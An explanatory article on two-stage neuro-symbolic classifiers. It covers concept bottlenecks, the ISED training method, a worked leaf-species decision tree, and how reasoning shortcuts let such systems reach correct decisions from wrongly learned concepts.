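# Does splitting a classifier into neural perception and an explicit program make its decisions easier to inspect?

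## How a two-stage classifier works and what inspecting it means

A classifier is a computer system that assigns an input to a category, such as a photograph to a species or an X-ray to a grade of disease. Most modern image classifiers are end-to-end networks, which are neural networks that learn to go from pixels to an answer with no named features in between. A two-stage classifier has a perception stage and a program stage. The perception stage is a neural network that turns the input into a short list of features people have words for, such as "serrate margin" for a leaf or "red light" for a street scene. Researchers call these features concepts. The program stage turns the list into a decision, using written rules, a fitted formula or a call to another model.

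Face and animal recognition systems from 2009 already predicted concepts first, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who describe this history in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design because a radiologist cannot test whether an end-to-end network would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, similarly describe networks that go straight from a leaf's image to its species as "harder to understand" than a network followed by a program.

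### From input to decision

The perception stage M maps an input image x to a list of concepts, c = M(x). The program P takes c and returns the decision, so the whole classifier is P(M(x)). P receives information about the image only through c, so if c omits something necessary for the decision, P cannot recover it.

One task that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use is a convenient example, although its output is a number rather than a category. The input is a row of up to seven handwritten symbols, each a digit or one of the four arithmetic operators. M classifies each symbol, and P, a few lines of Python, joins the symbols into a string and evaluates it. If the images show 1, + and 2 and M classifies them correctly, P returns 3. If M misclassifies the 1 as a 7, P returns 9.

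An end-to-end network with the same fault would output only 9, and its user would have to guess why. The two-stage system also produces a trace, which records the concepts that M predicted for one decision and the program steps that used them. Here the trace is "7, +, 2" followed by "7 + 2 = 9", so anyone who has the images can find the mistake.

The system produces a trace only when it processes an input. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) calls such readable intermediate states checkpoints and explains that designers usually fix the set of possible concepts in advance, while an opaque computation fills in the values. A person can therefore study P beforehand and learn how it treats any list of concepts, but cannot learn from P which list the network will produce for a particular image. Yang contrasts checkpoints with an ordinary decision tree,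 which is readable before any input arrives, and with post-hoc tools, which reconstruct an explanation after the network has finished.

Some programs contain a black-box call, a step that hands the work to a model whose rule nobody can read. For example, a program might send the concept list to GPT-4 and take the reply as its decision. The trace then contains the question and the answer, but not how GPT-4 got from one to the other. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use "black-box" more broadly, for any program that their training method accesses only through its inputs and outputs. Their few lines of Python are a black box in that sense, even though a beginner could read them. Only the first sense matters for inspection, which depends on whether a person can read the step.

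### Two kinds of training label

Designers can train M with concept labels or with final labels only. With concept labels, each training example is a triple (x, c, y) containing the image, the correct value of every concept, and the correct decision, so training can correct M on each concept, as Koh and colleagues do. With final labels only, each example is a pair (x, y), which doesn't include the correct concept values. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) report in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that most systems combining a network with symbolic rules are trained this way, because annotating every concept is expensive.

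It may seem odd that M can learn concepts without labels for them. The program supplies the missing link. M outputs probabilities, and if P returns exactly one answer for each list of concepts, the probability of an answer y is the total probability of all the lists that lead P to y:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, P(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the "+" and the "2", but for the first symbol it assigns 0.6 to "1" and 0.4 to "7". Then the answer 3 has probability 0.6 and the answer 9 has 0.4. If the training label is 3, training can make the right answer more probable only by making "1" more probable, so M gets better at recognising a 1 that nobody labelled.

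The sum quickly becomes unmanageable, because seven symbols with fourteen options each allow more than 100 million lists, including ungrammatical ones. And if P calls GPT-4, there is no formula to differentiate. ISED, a training method from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, avoids both problems by sampling lists from M's probabilities and running P on each. In their worked example, the images show 1 + 2, but one sampled list is "7, +, 2", with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. P returns 9, which is wrong. ISED scores the list by its least probable symbol, so the correction lowers the probability of the 7 and leaves the other two unchanged.

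Different concepts can lead to the same final label. In the arithmetic example, "7 + 2" and "3 × 3" both give 9, so a label of 9 doesn't identify which formula M was given. The many other formulas in the training set should resolve most of these ambiguities. In other tasks the training data may not resolve them, and M can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the decisions are correct but the concepts do not mean what their names suggest. Concept labels address this problem directly, but they require annotation and still allow leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name covers.

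### What "easier to inspect" can mean

People often claim that a model is interpretable without defining the term. Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and asked anyone making such a claim to first specify what they mean. Two of the meanings he distinguished matter most for two-stage classifiers.

A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this may depend on the size of the whole model or only on the length of one run through it. A decision tree, which is a branching series of tests, can be very large even if each path from top to bottom is short. No type of model is always simulatable, and a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules is less transparent than a small neural network.

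In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested simulatability by asking 1,000 online participants to run three kinds of model by hand. Participants then had to give the new output after a small change to the input, without space to redo the arithmetic. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried throughout. Guessing would have been right half the time.

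| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct after a change to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network with three hidden units | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

The neural network's 54% is indistinguishable from guessing. Almost a quarter of participants got even the decision tree wrong, and accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations rose. The inputs were numbers with meaningless names like "a" and "b", chosen so that participants couldn't use outside knowledge.

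In Lipton's other meaning, a model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment were simulatable for most people but not at all decomposable. A list of ten thousand plain-language rules would be decomposable but too long to simulate. In a two-stage classifier, decomposability also depends on the network, because the inputs to P are the outputs of M. If the "serrate margin" output does not track serrate margins, a rule that uses it no longer has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also warned against taking weights at face value, because the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. This is a problem for any program stage that consists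 of a fitted formula.

In a more recent position paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to turn such definitions into testable conditions. They accept that a user must be able to predict a model's output, but argue that this is not enough, partly because nobody could check it from pixels. A table of a model's answers to every ten-by-ten black-and-white image needs 2^100 rows, about 10^30, whereas a table over three yes-or-no concepts needs eight. On their account, a decision tree over individual pixels is not interpretable, because pixels are not concepts. Nor is a concept-based model whose second stage is an unrestricted neural network, because the user doesn't know what kind of rule to expect from it. These conditions are proposals, but the second exclusion rules out many systems whose intermediate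 concepts are readable.

### Four questions for any two-stage classifier

These distinctions lead to four questions:

1. Can a person read the rule in P?
2. Does each concept mean what its name suggests?
3. Does correcting a concept change the decision as it should?
4. Can people use what they see?

Whether a person can read the rule depends partly on its length. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but which no human can meaningfully process. A black-box call has no rule to read at all.

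The same paper requires the model and its user to agree on what each concept means. It proposes testing whether a change that makes an object look larger to the user also raises the model's score for "size". The more common check is to compare predicted concepts with human labels on images not used in training. Koh and colleagues rely on this check but warn that a network that has learned a coincidental pattern can score well if the test images are skewed.

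In an intervention, a user corrects a concept by replacing its predicted value and rerunning P. If the user changes the misread 7 to a 1, the formula program returns 3. This changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a knee in which swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its diagnosis, although reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. For interventions to work, the decision must depend on the input only through the concepts. If P also receives the image, the image can still affect the decision directly after the user has corrected the concept. The concept must also have its ordinary meaning, or the true value will be the wrong one to enter.

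Even when people can inspect a model, they may not be able to use what they see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Those who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were best at anticipating its output. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and people who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. A note flagging the unusual apartments nearly removed this difference, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing what was odd. The participants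 were laypeople and the models were simple sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to image classifiers, but the risk clearly could.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that systems joining a network to symbolic rules are typically "interpretable by design" when the symbolic reasoning is bounded in complexity and the neural and symbolic components share the same meanings. A user can then follow which symbols produced a prediction, and correct them. The paper grew out of a French research workshop in October 2026, and this claim is expert judgment, not an experimental result. Both conditions are hard to meet. The paper gives no number for "bounded". Slack and colleagues provide a rough indication, since their participants consistently failed on networks of more than about 100 operations, but the study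 tested no other kind of model at that size. Training on final labels does not ensure that the components share meanings. The conditions also don't address whether people do anything useful with a trace once they have it.

Marra and colleagues add that, even where the condition holds, a trace does not explain how the network produced its symbols. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. A trace is faithful to the program, since P did get 9 by adding 7 and 2. But it does not show why M classified that 1 as a 7, which could be due to a stray pen stroke or some quirk of the training images. Finding out takes other tools, such as methods that identify which of the network's internal components produced an output.

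## Leaf species from margin, shape and texture, with a written decision tree

The leaf classifier built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues is close to the best case for splitting a classifier in two. A neural network predicts a leaf's margin (its edge), shape and texture from a photograph, and a decision tree of 15 rules then picks one of 11 plant species. The tree has no fitted weights and uses terms from field guides. The researchers also built a version that calls GPT-4 instead of the tree, but a person can read only the tree.

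They call networks that predict the species directly inaccurate, wasteful of data and "harder to understand". They ran experiments on accuracy and data efficiency, but they rely on the design itself to support the claim about understanding, so the design is worth examining in detail.

### The rules

The researchers' project page on the blog DebugML shows the whole tree, which uses botanical terms. An "entire" margin is smooth, an "undulate" one is wavy, a "serrate" one has teeth like a saw, and a "serrulate" one has very fine teeth. A "lanceolate" leaf is long and narrow like a spearhead, an "ovate" leaf is widest near the stalk, and an "obovate" leaf is widest near the tip.

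Six margins, five shapes and four textures give 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible combinations. The last column shows how many each rule covers.

| Margin | Shape | Texture | Species | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serrate | any | any | *Ocimum basilicum* (basil) | 20 |
| indented | any | any | *Jatropha curcas* (physic nut) | 20 |
| lobed | any | any | *Platanus orientalis* (oriental plane) | 20 |
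| serrulate | any | any | *Citrus limon* (lemon) | 20 |
| entire | ovate | any | *Pongamia pinnata* (pongamia) | 4 |
| entire | lanceolate | any | *Mangifera indica* (mango) | 4 |
| entire | oblong | any | *Syzygium cumini* (Java plum) | 4 |
| entire | obovate | any | *Psidium guajava* (guava) | 4 |
| entire | elliptical | leathery | *Alstonia scholaris* (blackboard tree) | 1 |
| entire | elliptical | rough | *Terminalia arjuna* (arjun) | 1 |
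| entire | elliptical | glossy | *Citrus limon* (lemon) | 1 |
| entire | elliptical | smooth | *Punica granatum* (pomegranate) | 1 |
| undulate | elliptical | any | *Terminalia arjuna* (arjun) | 4 |
| undulate | lanceolate | any | *Mangifera indica* (mango) | 4 |
| undulate | ovate, oblong or obovate | any | *Syzygium cumini* (Java plum) | 12 |

Every combination of traits matches exactly one rule, so the tree always returns a single answer. The margin alone determines the species in 80 of the 120 combinations. Margin and shape together determine it in another 36, and only four require the texture. Anyone who has the three traits can therefore work out the species in a few seconds, which makes the tree simulatable in Lipton's sense.

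A reader can also find some of the tree's limits without running it. It has no rule for "none of these", so every leaf gets one of the 11 names. If the network correctly recognises the lobes of an oak leaf, the tree will label the leaf an oriental plane. An end-to-end network with 11 outputs has the same limitation, but someone would have to test it on oak leaves to learn which wrong name it gives them.

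### Following one mango leaf

Suppose the photograph shows a long, narrow mango leaf with a smooth edge. If the network outputs "entire, lanceolate, leathery", the tree returns mango. The texture doesn't affect the result, because the rule for entire, lanceolate leaves accepts any texture.

Now suppose the network reports "entire, elliptical, glossy" for the same leaf. The tree classifies that combination as lemon, but the user can compare the three words with the photograph and see that "elliptical" is wrong. Replacing it with "lanceolate" and rerunning the tree gives mango. The user needs to know what "lanceolate" means, but not what a mango leaf looks like. It doesn't matter whether "glossy" was right, because the rule that now applies ignores texture.

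Other mango leaves are harder to classify. *Mangifera indica*, a University of Florida (UF/IFAS) fact sheet, gives the margin as "entire, undulate" and the shape as "lanceolate to elongated-elliptic". The tree has mango rules for both margins, but only for the lanceolate shape. A leaf at the elliptic end of the range could reasonably be described as "elliptical", but every combination that contains "elliptical" leads to another species. A user could get the right answer only by entering "lanceolate", which would mean choosing the trait to fit a species they already knew.

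Adding a rule wouldn't solve this, because all the elliptical combinations are already assigned to other species. The three traits are an incomplete concept set, meaning they omit something needed to decide correctly. The paper cites the Landscape Plant Database of the American University of Beirut (AUB) as its source for the tree. The database's entry for the species, *Mangifera indica (Mango)*, also records leaf arrangement, vein pattern and blade size. The network predicts none of these, and a photograph of a single leaf may not show all of them. Still, a botanist could find this gap by comparing the table above with a fact sheet, without running the classifier.

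### How the network learns traits nobody labelled

The photographs come from *A Database of Leaf Images* (Chouhan, Kaul and colleagues, 2022). The classifier uses 330 of them for training, an average of 30 per species, and 110 for testing. Each image has a species label but no trait labels. The network is small, with four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), and it starts from random weights. It therefore has to learn about margins, shapes and textures from the species labels and the tree.

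The training method, ISED, is named after its four steps: infer, sample, estimate and descend. Solko-Breslin and colleagues illustrate them with a program that adds two handwritten digits, each either 0, 1 or 2. In their example, the images show a 1 and a 2, and the training label is their sum, 3.

In the inference step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible values of each digit. For the first digit, it gives 0.1 to "0", 0.6 to "1" and 0.3 to "2". For the second, it gives 0.2 to "0", 0.1 to "1" and 0.7 to "2".

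ISED samples pairs of digits from these probabilities and runs the program on each pair. In the example, it draws (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the program returns 3, 1 and 3.

**Estimate.** ISED scores each sum by multiplying the probabilities within a pair and adding the results for all the pairs that gave that sum:

$$\text{score}(3) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

$$\text{score}(1) = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

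The sums 0, 2 and 4 score zero because no sampled pair produced them. ISED then rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1, which turns 0.45 into about 0.97 and 0.12 into about 0.26. It compares the rescaled scores with a target of 1 for the correct sum and 0 for the others.

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to move its scores for this example towards the target. This works even if the program has no gradient, because the scores are only sums and products of the network's probabilities.

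Three samples give a rough estimate. None included the sum 4, which would have a probability of 0.21 if all nine pairs were listed. The researchers drew 100 samples per training example in most of their experiments, including the one on leaves. The leaf task also uses this multiply-and-add scoring, unlike the formula task.

The pair (2, 1) contributes to the score for 3 even though both of its digits are wrong. Raising the probability that the first digit is a 1 by 0.01 adds 0.007 to that score, while the same increase for a 2 adds only 0.001. Training therefore favours the right reading in this example, but only because the network already assigned a high probability to the second digit being a 2. Other training examples also help the network learn the right reading, such as a sum of 4, which can come only from 2 + 2.

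The leaf tree provides less help of this kind. Twenty combinations lead to basil, one for each pairing of "serrate" with a shape and a texture. Since the probabilities of the five shapes add up to 1, as do those of the four textures, the total is simply

$$p(\text{basil}) = p(\text{serrate})$$

The label "basil" therefore carries no information about the leaf's shape or texture. If the network names these correctly on basil leaves, it must have learned them from other species. A pomegranate label is much more informative, because only one combination leads to pomegranate:

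$$p(\text{pomegranate}) = p(\text{entire}) \times p(\text{elliptical}) \times p(\text{smooth})$$

Adding up the probabilities of trait combinations can also make a trace misleading. Suppose the network is certain that a margin is entire, gives 0.55 to "elliptical" and 0.45 to "lanceolate", and gives 0.4 to "leathery" and 0.2 to each of the other three textures. Mango then has a total probability of 0.45, because its total includes every texture. The blackboard tree has 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, and the three other species have 0.11 each. But the most probable value of each trait gives "entire, elliptical, leathery", which the decision tree maps to the blackboard tree. A system that decided by total probability and displayed the most probable traits would therefore answer mango while showing the traits of the blackboard tree. Designers can avoid this by running the decision tree once, on the most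 probable value of each trait, and using its result.

### Accuracy, and what nobody measured

ISED identified an average of 82.32% of the test leaves correctly over ten training runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared it with Scallop and DeepProbLog, two languages in which a designer can write the program as logical rules that training can calculate gradients through. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of every combination that leads to an answer, while Scallop can save time by keeping only the most probable combinations. With the same tree, Scallop reached 81.13% and DeepProbLog 39.70%. Random guessing would give about 9%.

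The gap between ISED and Scallop is about one leaf out of 110, and the standard deviation between runs was about four percentage points for each, so there is no real difference between them. DeepProbLog's low score is harder to explain. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using ISED's released code and added its own exact method.

| Training method | Original experiment | 2026 rerun |
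|---|---|---|
| ISED | 82.32% | 79.64% |
| Scallop (most probable combinations) | 81.13% | 77.09% |
| DeepProbLog | 39.70% | 43.27% |
| REINFORCE | 40.24% | 79.55% |
| DPNL (exact) | not included | 80.80% |

DPNL computes the same totals as DeepProbLog but scores almost twice as high, so DeepProbLog's low score must come from something in its set-up other than exact calculation. (The project page lists DeepProbLog at 81.13%, the same as Scallop, but the rerun supports the paper's much lower number.) REINFORCE, an older method that rewards the network for sampled traits that led to the right species, rose from 40% in the first experiment to 80% in the second. Comparisons between training methods on this task evidently depend a lot on implementation, but a well-trained network with this tree seems to get about 80% of the species right consistently.

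Making the decisions readable does not seem to reduce accuracy here. The researchers compared an end-to-end network only with their GPT-4 version, which scored 79.95% on the same leaf images, 3.82 points higher than the network. The end-to-end network therefore scored about 76%, roughly six points below the version with the tree. The botanical knowledge in the tree may partly make up for the small number of training images.

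The paper's three research questions cover accuracy, the number of program runs needed for training, and the amount of training data needed, but not understanding. The researchers used leaves only for the accuracy question and studied the other two with sums of handwritten digits. They had no trait labels, so they could not report how often the network named the margin, shape or texture correctly. They also did not ask any reader to inspect a trace, find a mistake or correct a trait. The 2026 rerun also reports only species accuracy. The 82% figure therefore measures how often the trace ends with the correct species, without showing whether the traits listed before it are correct.

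### Counting the ways to be right

The rules make it possible to work out how much freedom the species labels leave. Consider a network that classifies every leaf correctly and always names the same three traits for a given species. For basil it can use any of the 20 combinations that lead to basil. Adding up the last column of the table of rules for each species gives:

| Species | Combinations that lead to it |
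|---|---|
| Basil | 20 |
| Physic nut | 20 |
| Oriental plane | 20 |
| Lemon | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Pongamia | 4 |
| Mango | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Java plum | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Guava | 4 |
| Blackboard tree | 1 |
| Arjun | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Pomegranate | 1 |

These add up to 120, as they should. The network's choice for one species doesn't restrict its choice for another, so the number of possible codes is the product:

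$$20 \times 20 \times 20 \times 21 \times 4 \times 8 \times 16 \times 4 \times 1 \times 5 \times 1 = 1{,}720{,}320{,}000$$

All 1.7 billion codes give perfect species labels, but nearly all of them describe the leaves wrongly. There are even more ways to get perfect species labels if a network can assign different traits to different leaves of the same species.

Most of this freedom involves traits that the rules don't use. The same rule applies whether a basil leaf is called "serrate, ovate, smooth" or "serrate, oblong, leathery", so the decision doesn't change. If codes count as different only when different rules apply to them, 16 remain. Seven species have one rule each, and lemon, mango, Java plum and arjun have two each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

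The number that matters depends on what the system shows its user. If it displays all three traits, the larger number applies, and a user who reads "oblong, leathery" beside a basil leaf has little reason to believe either word. If it displays only the traits the matching rule used, the choice is much narrower, since a perfect classifier has to call basil "serrate". Even then, two perfect classifiers can contradict each other, since one could call every lemon leaf finely toothed while the other calls them all smooth-edged, elliptical and glossy.

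The smaller number is also less reassuring than it looks, because it concerns the words the network produces and not what it responds to in the photograph. The tree leads to basil exactly when the network outputs "serrate". A network could therefore recognise basil by its colour, its veins or the background of the photograph and then output "serrate", making the word in effect a second name for basil. The same applies to "indented" for physic nut and "lobed" for oriental plane. In a perfect classifier, only two words have to cover several species. At least four species need "entire" and at least three need "elliptical". Even then, the network could learn to recognise each of these species separately and assign the required word.

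The names have no effect on training. The paper lists "dentate" and "medium" where the project page has "indented" and "rough", and the classifier works the same way under either set, because each word is only a tag on one of the network's outputs. If a designer swapped two rules by mistake, so that serrate leaves were classified as oriental planes and lobed leaves as basil, training on species labels would work just as well. The network would learn to output "lobed" for basil, its accuracy would be unchanged, and its traces for both species would be false whenever it classified the leaf correctly.

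The count shows what the labels permit, but a trained network may behave differently. Lobes are conspicuous, so they might well be the easiest feature for a network to use in recognising an oriental plane. "Lobed" would then mean roughly what it should, at least among these 11 species. Checking this requires comparing the network's words with the leaves.

### Asking people about the traits

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ISED, compared two ways of naming the three traits for the same decision tree. One was a network trained with Scallop. The other was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that they prompted without further training. They then took the leaves for which the Scallop network led to the right species and Gemini led to the wrong one,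 and for each trait sampled 15 cases where the two systems gave different answers. Ten people recruited online saw each photograph with a description and a small picture of the trait, and said whether the Scallop network's word was correct.

| Result | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop network's word judged wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| How far participants agreed (Cohen's kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

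Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The predicted species was correct in all of these cases, but participants rejected most of the margins and shapes used to predict it.

These percentages are not the network's overall error rates, because the researchers chose cases in which another system disagreed with it. Traits on which both systems agreed are probably correct more often. The participants were also laypeople, who spent an average of six minutes and 16 seconds on 45 questions, or about eight seconds each, and a botanist might agree with the network more often. The experiment did not test a network trained with ISED, but ISED uses the same tree and the same kind of label, so it leaves the network the same freedom. The results are still good evidence that the tree can reach the correct species from traits that an ordinary user would reject.

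In one of their examples, a leaf looks oblong in the photograph because it is folded. Gemini called it "oblong", while the Scallop network called it "elliptical", which is the right shape for the species and leads to the right answer. A user who checked the trace against the photograph would see an apparent mistake, and changing "elliptical" to "oblong" could turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

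People hardly agree on texture (kappa of 0.05), so a user can't reliably check or correct it from a photograph. But the decision tree can identify the blackboard tree and the pomegranate only by using texture. Users can read the rule for those two species, but they can't reliably check one of the features it depends on.

Stein and colleagues also measured the tree's accuracy when general-purpose models supply the traits. These models have learned what words like "serrate" ordinarily mean, and no one had trained them to make this tree's answers correct. With traits from GPT-4o, the best of them, the tree gave the right species for 50.9% of the leaves, and with traits from Gemini it did so for 40.5%. In the same comparison, the Scallop network reached 81.1% and ISED 82.3%. Part of the gap must come from poor perception. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may identify leaf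 traits more accurately.

Better perception may not close the whole gap, though, because some traits are barely visible in the photographs. For one leaf, the tree gives the right species only if the margin is "serrulate". The Scallop network classified the margin as "serrulate" and Gemini classified it as "entire", and the researchers could not easily tell from the image which was correct. A system that described only what a person could see would sometimes get such a leaf wrong. A network trained on species labels can avoid the error by recognising the plant in some other way and supplying the word the tree requires.

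## Driving decisions and digit sums: correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

The leaf network could take a reasoning shortcut, reaching the right species through traits that people rejected. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) traces this problem to training on final labels alone. In a 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues explain it with two examples small enough to check by hand, one about handwritten digits and one about a self-driving car.

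### Sixty ways to read two sums

Suppose a network has to learn to read digits from two training examples in which only the sums are labeled. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network classifies one digit at a time, and the program adds the network's two outputs.

A network that reads the digits correctly gets both sums right. So does one that reads them like this:

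| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

For the first example the trace is "3 + 6 = 9". The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but both digits are wrong.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the training labels equally well, but only one is correct.

If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to classify a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. If they include 5 + 3 = 8 as well, it also has to classify a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2. Thousands more images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would not have this effect.

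### A pedestrian reported as a red light

The driving example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever it detects either one, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops exactly when it should. For a street with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the trace is "red light: yes; pedestrian: no; stop". A user who relied on the trace would believe that the network had detected a red light.

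Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light if no pedestrians are on the road.

| On the road | Concepts reported | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

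Tests under the ordinary rule would reveal no errors, but the ambulance would drive at pedestrians.

The shortcut also makes corrections risky. A user who notices that there is no red light might change that value to "no". If they leave "pedestrian" set to "no", the program returns "go", so an accurate but partial correction has made a safe decision dangerous. Formal verification has a similar weakness. Engineers could prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is true, but this would not prove that it stops for people on the road.

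Marconato and colleagues do not rule out using such systems. A shortcut does no harm if a user only wants accurate decisions that obey the rules, and if the rules and the kinds of scene stay the same. This argument reasonably defends the car's decisions, but not its traces, which can still contain wrongly learned concepts.

A network can also follow a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the labels for the digit 6 from a training set and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for outputs that break the rules, avoided the "9" in 100% of cases and recognised none of the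 6s. DeepProbLog avoided it in 93.7% and also recognised none. Only two of the seven rule-based systems learned to recognise most 6s. The other systems' failures are not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because those systems got the 6s wrong.

### Counting shortcuts

The theory compares the true concepts in an image, g, with the concepts the network reports. A map α takes each true list to the reported one. In a correct network, α leaves every list unchanged. In the driving example, it turns "pedestrian only" into "red light only". A shortcut is any other map that satisfies

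$$P(\alpha(g)) = P(g)$$

for every list g in the training data, where P is the program. Label accuracy tests only this equation. The correct map and every shortcut satisfy it equally well, so label accuracy cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the maps that fit. Subtracting the correct one gives the number of shortcuts:

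$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[P(\alpha(g)) = P(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The driving example has four possible lists. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so each can turn into any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts, even though the training data contain every combination. In general, M lists that share an answer multiply the number of maps by M^M. With a green light as a third concept, and "go" only for a green light with no red light and no pedestrian, seven lists lead to "stop" and the number of maps rises to 7^7 = 823,543. (The 1.7 billion codes for the leaf tree came from a similar count, with one code per species.)

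The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The true concepts are enough to determine the decision, which wasn't so for the mango leaves.
- Each image has one correct list of concepts.
- The program returns one answer for each list.

The formula also leaves out networks that split probability between lists, for example by giving equal probability to "red light only" and "pedestrian only". A count of zero rules these out too if mixing lists that lead to different answers cannot make the system more certain of an answer. Systems that add up the probabilities of lists, such as DeepProbLog, meet this condition.

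Ideally, designers would check a task for shortcuts before training anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete when the correct reading is known and no two symbols share a reading. If someone finds a wrong reading that fits all the rules, anyone can verify it quickly. But proving that none exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in every case. Counting the shortcuts under the same conditions is #P-complete, which is generally believed to be harder still.

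Checking whether two concepts can be swapped is not enough either. In one of their examples, three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two breaks a rule, but the readings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy all the rules, just as (0, 1, 2) does.

These results concern the worst case, and small tasks are often manageable. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to list the alternative readings. The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench collects tasks prone to shortcuts and includes a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues note that countrss has to assume the network processes each object separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large.

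### Label accuracy and concept accuracy

The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues included the full BDD-OIA task, which has four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. They used DeepProbLog, which guarantees that the output obeys the rules. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the system finds, up to a maximum of 100.

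| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Final labels, with a penalty for overusing a few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Final labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Final labels, concept labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

When trained only on final labels, the system chose actions about as well as any other version, but it identified concepts much less accurately. For some actions, the network output the same list of concepts regardless of what was in the scene.

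Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100, because even a network trained directly on the concepts reached only about 60. Some annotations were also poor, marking the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many scenes. The 21-point gain from adding concept labels is a better indication of how much the shortcuts matter, though it came with a loss of about three points on the actions.

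The gap between correct answers and correct concepts is wider with digit sums. In one task, the researchers trained systems on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Logic Tensor Networks, which turn rules into degrees of truth, scored 98.1 and 0.3. Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so these networks had learned to misread them consistently.

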